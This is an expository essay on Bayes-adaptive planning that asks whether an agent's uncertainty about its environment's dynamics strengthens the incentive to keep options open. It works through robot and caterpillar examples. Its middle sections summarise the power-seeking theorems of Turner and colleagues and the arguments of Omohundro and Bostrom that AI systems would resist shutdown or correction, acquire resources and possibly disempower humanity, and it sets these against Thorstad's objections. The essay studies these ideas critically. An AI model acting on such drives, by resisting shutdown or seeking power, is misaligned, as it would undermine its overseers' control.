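# Bayes-adaptive planning and the value of keeping options open under uncertain dynamics

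## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

Bayes-adaptive planning is a method for making a series of decisions in an environment whose workings are partly unknown. The agent starts by assigning a probability to each of a set of possible environments. It revises those probabilities as it acts and observes, and it takes future revisions into account when choosing what to do. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequential decisions. It is relevant to a well-known argument that almost any goal gives a rational agent reason to keep its options open and gather resources. The best-known theorems behind that argument describe agents that already know how their environment behaves.

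Suppose a delivery robot carrying a parcel for the workshop reaches a fork in a corridor. The left branch is a one-way ramp down to a room. The right branch leads to a hall with a red door and a blue door. One door opens into the workshop and the other into a storeroom, and each locks behind the robot. The robot knows that the ramp and the red door lead to the same room, but not which room that is. Going left commits the robot to that room, while going right keeps both rooms within reach for one more move. Does the robot have more reason to go right when it doesn't know where the doors lead than when it does?

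An agent that may be wrong about its surroundings seems to need room for correction, which is a reason for keeping its options open. But those options are worth little if the agent cannot tell them apart, as when a robot must choose between doors that it cannot distinguish.

### The robot's problem as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with states, actions, dynamics, rewards and a discount rate. The robot's states are the fork, the hall and the two rooms. Its actions are left and right at the fork, and red and blue in the hall. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after each action in each state; here they amount to the floor plan. Delivery to the workshop earns a reward of 1, and delivery to the storeroom earns 0. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, such as "right at the fork, then red".

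The return is the total reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, it is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. Let γ be 0.9. A delivery by the ramp takes one move and has a return of 1, while a delivery through the hall comes a move later and has a return of 0.9. Murphy reads 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so the robot plans as if it had a one-in-ten chance of breaking down at every move. That is the price of going through the hall.

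The optimal value of a state is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from there. It satisfies Bellman's equation,

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V\*(s′) ],

in which R is the expected reward, P gives the dynamics and the sum runs over possible next states s′. If the robot knows which door is which, the hall has an optimal value of 1, and turning right at the fork is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

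But the robot does not know which of two floor plans is correct, because both fit its information. Under plan A the ramp and the red door lead to the workshop, and under plan B they lead to the storeroom. Each plan has different dynamics and so defines a different MDP. The robot's prior is the probability it gives to each plan before it observes anything, say one half. Its posterior is the probability it gives to each plan after an observation.

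Suppose that a lathe is running in the workshop. To a robot standing in the hall, the noise seems to come from the workshop's door four times in five, and from the other door one time in five because of echoes. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each plan by the probability which that plan gave to the observation, then rescales so that the results sum to 1. If the noise seems to come from the red door, the posterior for plan A is

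(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) applies the same rule to whole transition functions. Given a history of states and actions, the posterior on the dynamics is proportional to the probability of that history under those dynamics times their prior. *EUBRL* (2025) defines a policy as Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected return when each choice may depend on both the state and the belief. "Go right, listen, and take the noisier door" is a policy of this kind.

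### Chance and ignorance

The robot in the lathe example faces two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, which determines the echo independently on each visit to the hall, with odds the robot knows. The other is ignorance of the floor plan, which has been fixed since the building went up but which the robot has not learned yet.

A single probability may not show whether an outcome is random each time or fixed but unknown. If the unexplained red door were replaced with a turntable that spins at every use and lets the robot out in the workshop half the time, the probability that one parcel arrives would still be one half. But the probability that two deliveries both succeed is 1/4 by turntable and 1/2 through the red door, because the door leads to the same place each time. The robot can therefore learn where the red door leads by watching one trolley go through it, whereas watching ten go through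 the turntable doesn't help it predict where the eleventh will come out.

Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, make this distinction using the usual technical terms, aleatoric uncertainty for chance and epistemic uncertainty for ignorance. Noise enters the dynamics independently at every instant, whereas an unknown parameter is fixed and acts the same way throughout. A small error about the parameter therefore grows into a systematic bias, and over long horizons such errors tend to dominate. For an agent that has to act, the practical difference is that only epistemic uncertainty has a value of information, which is the gain in expected return from learning something before choosing.

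Whether an uncertainty counts as ignorance or chance depends on the model, however. Sale and colleagues give the example of a pendulum released by hand. Uncertainty about its starting angle is ignorance if the model treats the angle as one fixed number that a better sensor would reveal, but chance if the model treats each release as a new draw from the natural variation of human hands. It is also possible to be ignorant about a chance, as a robot would be if it knew it faced a turntable but not how often the turntable stopped at the workshop.

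Bayes' rule also cannot help when the true plan is missing from the robot's list, because it only shifts probability among the plans already there. If both doors led to the storeroom, plans A and B would both be wrong, and no amount of listening would correct the robot's beliefs. Sale and colleagues call this structural uncertainty, and they point out that no one can tell from within a model whether it is the right one.

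A known-dynamics agent is one that plans optimally and is certain of the correct dynamics, which may include chance. A robot that knows the turntable's dynamics is a known-dynamics agent even though it cannot predict any individual delivery. The literature does not always distinguish chance from uncertainty about the dynamics. For example, Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* discusses choices that leave more or less "up to chance", but measures this by the agent's own probabilities, which combine both kinds of uncertainty.

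### Where the question came from

The argument about keeping options open grew out of worries about advanced AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that persist unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose only aim is to win games against good players. The robot can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to get more computing power and more money for tutors, because both would help it win. Omohundro also describes an "exploration drive" to search for further resources, which only makes sense for an agent that does not yet know where they all are, but does not ask whether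 that ignorance strengthens the other drives.

The standard formulation is the instrumental convergence thesis of Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom argues that certain instrumental values are convergent because achieving them would help an agent to reach almost any final goal, in many different situations. He concludes that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His headings cover self-preservation, the preservation of one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He does not give keeping options open its own heading, but Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists it among the convergent goals that writers in this tradition have proposed.

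Bostrom does touch on ignorance of the environment. He acknowledges that an agent that doesn't know whether it has powerful rivals would face strategic complications that nobody fully understands, and that his examples might need qualifying as a result.

Gallow objects that the thesis conflates the claim that resources or power would be valuable to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, yet few people set out to become one, because the attempt demands too much and usually fails. The same distinction applies to the robot's fork. Having both rooms within reach is good in itself, but the robot must use a move to get that access, and whether the move is worthwhile depends on what the robot can do from the hall.

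*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of these informal arguments. It proves that in MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. It also defines POWER, a measure of how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible rewards. The paper considers a fork much like the robot's, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. It suggests that such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

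The theorems of Turner and colleagues allow for chance but not for ignorance of the dynamics, because an optimal policy is by definition the best one for the actual dynamics, and an agent that follows it behaves as though it knew them. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, and they name partially observable environments, in which the agent does not see the whole state, as a subject for future work. Ignorance of the dynamics is a form of partial observability. Murphy treats a decision problem with unknown parameters as a partially observable one in which the agent sees the state but not the parameters, just as the robot has not seen the floor plan.

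An appendix to the same paper gives some reason to doubt that the conclusions carry over unchanged. It describes an environment with an enormous number of actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and all the remaining actions lead to the third. An agent that knows the dynamics can reach three final states on the right and two on the left. An agent that has explored at random for any reasonable length of time has almost certainly found both final states on the left but only one on the right, and Turner and colleagues grant that, in a sense, the left gives this agent more power. They model it as an agent with a stock of policies it knows about. It has no prior over what the untried actions might do and does not plan its own learning, so the example doesn't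 show how a Bayes-adaptive agent would choose.

### Two comparisons

We can test the effect of ignorance by keeping the agent and its goal the same and varying only whether it knows the dynamics. Here are the robot's expected returns at the fork. When it doesn't know which of the two plans holds, each has a probability of one half.

| What the robot knows | Ramp | Hall | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
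| Plan A holds | 1 | 0.9 | Ramp |
| Plan B holds | 0 | 0.9 | Hall |
| Neither plan; lathe running | 0.5 | 0.72 | Hall |
| Neither plan; lathe silent | 0.5 | 0.45 | Ramp |

The 0.72 is 0.9 × 0.8, the discount for one move times the chance of identifying the workshop correctly by sound. The 0.45 is 0.9 × 0.5, the same discount times the chance that a blind guess is right.

A robot that knew the plan would go right under only one of the two plans. A robot that doesn't know the plan goes right under both if the lathe is running and under neither if it is silent. So not knowing the plan can make the robot go right when it otherwise wouldn't, or keep it from going right when it otherwise would. In this building, which of these happens depends on whether the robot will learn anything between entering the hall and choosing a door.

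"More reason" to keep options open could mean that an agent does so more often or that it gains more by doing so, and the first does not imply the second. In the table, a robot that knows which plan holds does better in the hall than on the ramp by 0.4, averaged over the two plans (it loses 0.1 under plan A and gains 0.9 under plan B). For the unsure robot with the lathe running, the advantage is only 0.22. Being unsure therefore makes the robot more likely to choose the hall but reduces the hall's advantage over the ramp.

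The other comparison keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. It measures the share of possible goals for which a given action is best. Turner and colleagues, Tarsney and Gallow each make "most goals" precise in this way, though they weight the goals differently. The agent knows its own goal, and the uncertainty is that of whoever is predicting what it will do.

Suppose the robot knows that plan A holds and does not discount. Both rooms lie beyond the hall, so the hall is at least as good as the ramp for any goal concerning the two rooms, and strictly better for every goal that ranks the storeroom above the workshop. Now suppose instead that the robot does not know the plan and the lathe is silent. The ramp, the red door and the blue door then all give the same lottery, or probability distribution over outcomes, with an even chance of either room. If an option is an outcome or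 a lottery that the agent can still bring about, the robot in the hall has two doors but only one option, the same one the ramp would have given it, so no goal about the rooms favours the hall any longer.

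## What do option-counting theorems prove when the agent knows its environment?

A robot that knew plan A and did not discount future rewards would find the hall at least as good as the ramp for every goal concerning the two rooms. Turner and colleagues prove general theorems about such comparisons. They swap a goal's values among the outcomes in every possible way and count how many of the resulting goals favour each action.

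### Swapping the values of outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the count with a simplified version of Pac-Man. A ghost kills the player if he goes left, but if he goes right he survives and can finish with either a cherry or an apple. A utility function can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways.

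| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Two of every three assignments favour staying alive, whatever the particular numbers are. Take any utility function that ranks death strictly highest. Swapping the values of death and the cherry gives a function that ranks the cherry highest, and swapping the values of death and the apple gives one that ranks the apple highest. The same swap never turns two different functions into the same one, because repeating the swap restores the original. The two swaps can't produce the same function either, since the cherry and the apple can't both rank strictly highest. So every utility function that favours death has two counterparts of its own that favour survival.

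The orbit of a utility function is the set of all variants that such swaps produce. If survival led to n outcomes instead of two, each function favouring death would have n counterparts favouring survival. Turner and colleagues had left open whether several swaps guarantee such a ratio, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do. They also extended the count to agents that do not optimise, as long as changing some parameter can redirect the agent from one outcome to another.

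In the proof, the step from the agent's values to its actions relies on the agent knowing the dynamics. An agent that ranks the cherry highest goes right because it knows that going right can get it the cherry, and an agent that ranks the apple highest goes right because it knows that this can get it the apple.

### Visit distributions

Few environments end after one choice, so Turner and colleagues need a more general account of what an agent can bring about. They use the visit distribution of a policy, which records how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state:

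f(s′) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s′ at time t),

where the sum runs over all times t = 0, 1, 2, … The value of a policy is then each state's reward times its discounted visits, added up over all states.

Their main example is easier to follow as a building. The agent starts at a junction, from which it can enter room 0, the left wing or the right wing. It can never leave room 0, and it can never return to the junction from either wing. The left wing has rooms 1 and 2, and the agent can stay in room 1 but must leave room 2 as soon as it has arrived. The right wing has rooms 3 and 4, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. With γ = 0.9, these are the visit distributions from rooms 0, 1 and 3:

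| Starting room | Plan | Discounted visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay | 10 to room 0 |
| 1 | Stay | 10 to room 1 |
| 1 | Alternate | 5.26 to room 1, 4.74 to room 2 |
| 3 | Stay | 10 to room 3 |
| 3 | Move once, then stay | 1 to room 3, 9 to room 4 |
| 3 | Alternate | 5.26 to room 3, 4.74 to room 4 |

Turner and colleagues consider only visit distributions that are uniquely best for some reward function and discount rate, which they call non-dominated. Alternating between rooms 3 and 4 is dominated because its visits are a weighted average of those for staying in room 3 and those for moving to room 4 and staying there. If one room has a higher reward, the agent does better to settle in that room. Alternating between rooms 1 and 2 is non-dominated because an agent rewarded for being in room 2 has no better way of spending time there.

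### POWER

For Turner and colleagues, power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging a state's optimal value over a distribution of reward functions, with two adjustments:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's present state, which it can no longer affect. The discounted visits after the present step add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

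Let the reward of each room be an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent in room 0 will receive that room's reward at every later step whatever it does, so the POWER of room 0 is the mean of one draw, 1/2. An agent in room 3 can spend every later step in whichever of rooms 3 and 4 is better, so the POWER of room 3 is the mean of the larger of two draws. The chance that both draws fall below x is x², so the larger one has density 2x and mean

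∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3.

Room 1's POWER falls in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the agent can collect a high reward in room 2 only every other step.

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If only room 0 ever carried a reward, room 0 would have the most POWER. To say that room 3 generally has more, Turner and colleagues extend the idea of an orbit from single reward functions to distributions over them. One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if, within every orbit, at least as many distributions give it strictly more POWER than the other state as give it strictly less. They compare this to a vote among the orbit's members. A distribution that treats all states alike, such as the uniform one above, is the only member of its orbit, so the first state must have at least as much POWER as the second under that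 distribution.

Their Proposition 6.6 links POWER to options. If the visit distributions available from one state include a copy of every non-dominated one available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions. A copy is the same pattern of visits with some pairs of states swapped. For example, swapping room 1 with room 3 and room 2 with room 4 turns both of room 1's visit distributions into ones available from room 3.

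### Which actions are optimal for most goals

Proposition 6.9 applies the same idea to a choice between actions. The visit distributions available after going right at the junction include a copy of those available after going left. The agent can also settle in room 4, which has no counterpart on the left. Going right is therefore optimal for at least as many reward functions in every orbit as going left is, at any discount rate. It also leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions, provided the agent cannot return to the junction after going left.

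The robot's fork does not meet this condition. The robot reaches a room in one move by the ramp and in two by the hall, so with γ = 0.9 no relabelling of states can match the ramp's visits to any of the hall's. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetries Proposition 6.9 requires are hard to satisfy.

Theorem 6.13 requires less symmetry because it covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future (corresponding to γ = 1), for which only the long-run share of time in each state matters. Suppose one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and any remaining non-dominated patterns involve different states. Then, for most reward functions, an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. The robot can end up in two places through the hall but only one by the ramp, and the extra move no longer affects the result.

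A corollary covers shutdown, which researchers often model as a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could instead settle in at least two other states, optimal policies tend not to end in shutdown. This result is about where the agent settles, and an agent can usually pass through a state without settling there. But it can't leave shutdown, so a policy that doesn't end in shutdown must never enter it.

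Turner (2019) gives an example from noughts and crosses in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that accompanied the paper. In one position, a single move keeps five final boards within reach, while every other move ends the game. With uniform rewards and an agent that cares a lot about the future, the move that prolongs the game is best for half of all reward functions, and each of the others is best for a tenth. The opponent follows a fixed policy that is part of the dynamics, so the agent knows how the opponent will reply. Against an unfamiliar opponent, the same five boards might still be possible, but the agent might not know how to reach the one it wanted.

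More POWER does not always make an action optimal for more goals. Turner and colleagues give an example where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. A row of three rooms reproduces these numbers. An agent outside can enter the near room or the middle room, can stay in any room indefinitely, and can move only from near to middle and from middle to far. The near room gives access to all three rooms, so its POWER is 3/4 when γ approaches 1 (the mean of the largest of three uniform draws). The middle room gives access to two and has POWER 2/3. But entering the near room is optimal only if that room has the highest reward, which is true for a third of reward functions. Otherwise, the agent reaches the best room sooner by entering the middle room first.

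The example shows the difference between POWER, which depends on how well an agent can do on average, and optimality for most goals, which depends on how often an action is best. The robot's fork showed a similar difference between how often an agent chooses the hall and how much it gains there.

### What the proofs assume

The theorems cover MDPs with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent sees the whole state and follows an optimal policy. They also require symmetries that let one set of futures contain a copy of another. The strongest conclusions apply to irreversible choices. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is at most 0.1 for the robot.

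Theorem 6.13 can apply to random dynamics, but Turner and colleagues remark that irregular randomness can make its condition hard to meet. Suppose that in the Pac-Man example the route to the cherry kills the player one time in ten and the route to the apple one time in five, and that the agent knows these odds. The agent can still be certain of dying but not of getting either fruit, so swapping outcomes no longer turns the result of going left into a possible result of going right. The theorem doesn't apply, but the count is unchanged, because a 90% chance of the cherry and a 10% chance of death is better than certain death whenever the cherry is better than death. The symmetry is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the conclusion. An appendix to Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the counting to lotteries.

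In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner also notes that people rarely specify the MDP for a task, but that not knowing the model does not imply that it violates the theorems. He prefers to argue that every reasonable model of the task would show the same tendencies, rather than defend one particular model. This is a sensible reply for someone predicting an agent's behaviour, but it does not cover an agent that is itself unsure which model is correct, such as the robot that knows neither floor plan.

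### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to using these results as evidence that AI systems may permanently disempower humanity. That conclusion depends on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue something like power so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, contrasts this with the weaker claims that power would help with many goals and that many agents would pursue some of it. For example, most people want money and work to get it, but few would rob a bank.

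The theorems support the weaker claims at most. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the tendency to avoid shutdown extends to accumulating resources at others' expense, and they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Thorstad also objects to weighting every permutation of a reward function equally, because people design reward functions deliberately. He imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If helping is the best of the four, three quarters of the permutations of the correct moral values rank a harmful act highest, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

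Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect that avoiding harmful power-seeking may still be difficult. They may be right, but counting permutations can't establish how hard that design problem is.

Another objection concerns what counts as a separate state. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does nothing harmful. If Dreamland is large enough, its futures contain copies of everything available elsewhere, and by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions favour going in. If this is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. One could instead reply that a sensible agent would regard all the states of Dreamland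 as much the same. But then the number of states no longer determines which option the agent prefers, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown loses its support too.

The best reply is probably to accept that the count depends on which differences between states matter for the agent's possible goals. Turner comes close to this in an exchange with a reviewer, John Wentworth, in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. Wentworth complained that the theory treats the whole world as one unstructured state, which makes it hard to discuss resources or which parts of the world an agent cares about. Turner agreed. He liked having a measure that did not depend on how states are described, but said that more detailed theories probably should depend on it. The theorems can still apply where goals do distinguish the outcomes, as with the cherry and the apple.

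Thorstad's remaining complaint is that the modelled agents are intelligent enough to overpower humanity but don't understand why they shouldn't. He cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. Turner had already given the standard reply in his dissertation: an AI may know what people want and still not be motivated to do it. Thorstad accepts the distinction between understanding and motivation, but he wants an argument that the motivation will be missing, which the theorems do not provide.

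Tarsney is between the two sides. He agrees that the theorems make restrictive assumptions, including that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards received at separate times. But he thinks the idea that power is useful for most goals is partly right, and he defends a version of it for agents with any utility function over final outcomes.

### Turner's later assessment

In May 2022 Turner wrote in his dissertation that the theorems suggest an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most possible goals conflict with human ones. He also predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

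A year later he added a note, dated 16 May 2023, to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems describe a policy that is optimal for a reward function, as though the agent had adopted the reward as its goal. In training, as Turner and Tadepalli explain, reward is used to adjust a neural network's parameters. This shapes how the network behaves in new situations, but does not guarantee that it will try to maximise reward there.

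Turner's criticism concerns the step from optimal policies to trained systems. It doesn't address what an agent would do if it did plan to maximise expected return, and the theorems don't fully answer that question either. In a comment on *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* (Turner, 2020), a reader suggested that an agent with a single fixed goal might favour powerful states simply because it is unsure about the world, much as people with more money cope better with unforeseen events. Counting permutations of the goal can't test this suggestion, because the goal stays the same. The suggestion depends instead on how the agent should plan when its beliefs about the dynamics can change.

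## How does a Bayes-adaptive agent plan?

A Bayes-adaptive agent doesn't know how its environment works, but it can still plan in the ordinary way because it treats its own beliefs as part of its situation. When it compares two actions, it considers where each might take it and what it would believe once it got there.

### Adding beliefs to the state

Suppose the delivery robot has just entered the hall and heard the lathe. Its probability for plan A is now 0.8 or 0.2, depending on which door the noise seemed to come from. The robot is in the same place either way, but the door it should choose depends on this probability. A description of its situation therefore has to include its belief. A hyperstate is a pair (s, b), where s is the physical state and b is the belief, which assigns a probability to each MDP the agent might be in.

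The Bayes-adaptive MDP is the planning problem whose states are these pairs. To build one, we need a set of candidate MDPs, a prior over them and Bayes' rule. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, set out the case in which the agent knows its rewards but not its dynamics. Let T stand for one candidate for the dynamics and b(T) for its probability. If the agent takes action a in state s, its probability of reaching s′ is the average over the candidates:

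P_b(s′|s,a) = Σ b(T) T(s′|s,a).

Once the agent has reached s′, Bayes' rule gives it a new belief b′:

b′(T) = b(T) T(s′|s,a) / P_b(s′|s,a).

The Bellman equation for hyperstates is then

V\*(s,b) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P_b(s′|s,a) V\*(s′,b′) ].

This is the ordinary equation with a belief next to each state. The belief b′ on the right-hand side is different for each s′, so the plan accounts for future learning. The agent values each s′ using what it would learn by arriving there. For the robot at the fork, going right leads to one of two hyperstates, depending on the noise. Both are worth 0.8, so the equation gives the same 0.72 for going right as before.

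The agent does not know its environment's dynamics, but it can use its prior and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every next hyperstate, so its uncertainty about the dynamics becomes randomness in the transitions between hyperstates. The Bayes-adaptive MDP is therefore an ordinary MDP with known dynamics, and any method for solving MDPs would in theory solve it, as Hau and Abate (2026) note in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) shows that solving it is worthwhile because a policy's expected return in the Bayes-adaptive MDP equals its average return across environments drawn from the prior, including whatever it loses while learning.

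However, the probabilities in this MDP come from the agent's beliefs, so an agent with a poor prior can plan perfectly according to those beliefs and still do badly in the actual building.

### From Bellman to Duff

The idea is almost as old as the Bellman equation. Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, sorted decision problems into levels. At the lowest level, each decision has a definite result. At the next, the result is random with known probabilities, and above that, the probabilities are fixed but unknown. For problems with unknown probabilities, they proposed a state that combines the physical state with an "information pattern" recording what the decision-maker has learned, and they derived a recurrence on the pair.

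A belief about an unknown probability is a curve, which is awkward to store in a table. Bellman and Kalaba avoided this problem for a system that receives a random push, of size 1 or 0, at every step. After m ones and n zeros, Bayes' rule gives the same belief whatever order they came in, so a planner that knows the prior can store m and n instead of the curve. In a larger MDP, it can keep a count for every combination of state, action and next state. The belief is then usually a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, and *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) explains that the distribution's parameters capture everything the agent has experienced.

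*Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (Silver, 1963) dropped the usual assumption that the decision-maker knows these quantities exactly. Martin (1967) turned a doctoral thesis on the subject into a book, *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*. Kurano (1972) named Martin as a source of the Bayesian analysis in *Discrete-Time Markovian Decision Processes with an Unknown Parameter*. The term "Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes" appears in the subtitle of Duff's (2002) thesis, *Optimal learning*, which recent papers commonly cite for the formulation. Lidayan and colleagues also credit Duff with the view that a learning algorithm is a policy in this larger MDP, since it chooses an action for every history the agent might have.

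### Two trips

Now suppose the robot has to make two trips and returns to its starting point after each one. A familiar route always gives a reward of 0.55. A new route gives a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and it works with the same unknown probability on every trip. The robot considers all values of that probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, and it does not discount future rewards.

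After m successes and n failures on the new route, the robot's probability that the next attempt will work is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2). That is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

We can find the best plan by working backwards. If the robot has tried the new route and it worked, the robot should take it again, because 2/3 is more than 0.55. If it failed, the robot should go back to the familiar route, because 1/3 is less than 0.55. Trying the new route first is therefore worth

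0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108,

while taking the familiar route twice is worth 1.10. Taking the familiar route first and the new one second is worth only 1.05, because the robot learns about the new route too late to use the information.

So a Bayes-optimal robot starts with the new route, even though it expects to earn 0.05 less on that trip. The information raises its expected earnings on the second trip from 0.55 to 0.608, which slightly more than makes up for this loss. If the familiar route earned more than 5/9, or about 0.556, trying the new route would no longer be worthwhile. With three trips, the robot would have more chances to use the information, and starting with the new route would be worth 1.725, compared with 1.65 for always taking the familiar one.

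The robot tries the new route because the result could change what it does next. If it knew that the new route worked exactly half the time, a success would teach it nothing, and it should stay with the familiar route. It should also stay with the familiar route if it has already seen nine successes and nine failures on the new one, because one more success would only raise the probability to 11/21, or about 0.52, which is still less than 0.55.

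### Planners that ignore future learning

The full problem is difficult to solve, so a common simplification is to plan in the average MDP, which *EUBRL* calls the mean MDP. Its dynamics are the averages P_b, with the belief b held fixed during planning. The agent revises its belief and replans after each observation, but no plan accounts for later revisions.

In the two-trip example, an agent that plans in the average MDP expects a reward of 0.5 from the new route every time, so it chooses the familiar one. Because taking the familiar route gives it no information about the new one, it will make the same choice on every later trip. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace this approach to a 1965 report by Cozzolino and colleagues, who warned that if a very good policy looked bad at the outset, the agent might never gather the evidence to recognise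 it.

An agent that plans with a fixed belief treats its ignorance as chance, as if the red door's destination were redrawn at random each time the door was opened. Lin and colleagues describe the same effect in simulations. Drawing new dynamics from the belief at every step reproduces the average MDP, whereas keeping one draw for a whole episode keeps the steps correlated.

Another substitute is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one MDP from its belief and acts as though it were the true one. In the two-trip example, the agent draws a probability between 0 and 1 and takes the new route if the number is above 0.55, which happens 45% of the time. How often it explores depends on how likely the new route is to be better, and it ignores how useful the information would be. It is as likely to take an untested route on the last trip as on the first, even though nothing it learns on the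 last trip can help it.

Here are the expected returns of the three planners in the two-trip example and at the robot's fork with the lathe running. The Thompson sampler makes a new draw before every choice.

| Planner | Two trips | Fork with lathe running |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1.108 | 0.72 |
| Average MDP | 1.100 | 0.50 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.074 | 0.56 |

At the fork, the average-MDP planner goes down the ramp. It predicts a noise in the hall but plans as if the noise won't change its belief about the doors, so it values going right at only 0.45. It gives up access to one of the rooms because it doesn't account for soon being able to tell them apart. The Thompson sampler draws plan A half the time, and when it does, it also goes down the ramp.

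Thompson sampling does worst over the two trips but improves if there are many more. As evidence accumulates, its draws cluster around the true probability and it settles on the better route. Averaged over the prior, its earnings approach 0.65 per trip, while the average-MDP planner stays at 0.55. Thompson sampling is a reasonable way to learn over a long period, but only the Bayes-optimal planner weighs the reward given up for each observation against the observation's later use. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast with both Thompson sampling and optimism, which favors uncertain actions by assuming they will turn out well.

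Ignoring future learning can reduce return by much more than it does in the two-trip example. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a caterpillar that hatches on a weed that provides a reward of 21 per meal. A nearby bush has a 0.1 probability of providing 150 per meal and otherwise provides nothing. Each move between the two plants subtracts 5 from the reward. With γ = 0.95, eating the weed forever has a return of 420. Going to the bush, taking one bite and returning if there is no food has an expected return of 600.

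A caterpillar that only compares fixed policies never makes the journey. It values staying on the weed at 420, moving to the bush for good at 280 and going back and forth at −100. None of these is the plan it would actually follow, which is to look and then decide. (The authors treat the food as an unknown reward, but it is a fact about the environment, and the caterpillar's goal of eating well is never in doubt.)

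A Bayes-optimal caterpillar does not always explore either. If γ is below about 0.82, the delay and the loss from travel outweigh the possible benefit, so it stays on the weed and never finds out about the bush.

### The value of a position and the value of knowledge

An agent might want to be in the hall because it is a good place to be, or because of what it has learned by going there. Lidayan and colleagues separate these two sources of value. Let b₀ be the agent's prior and b its present belief. They define the value of opportunity of a state as V\*(s,b₀), the value of being there with nothing learned. The value of information is the remainder:

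V\*(s,b) − V\*(s,b₀).

The value of the hyperstate is the sum of the two. The hall's value divides as follows once the robot has arrived and heard the lathe if it is running.

| What the robot knows | Value of opportunity | Value of information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which plan holds, from the start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither plan; lathe running | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Neither plan; lathe silent | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

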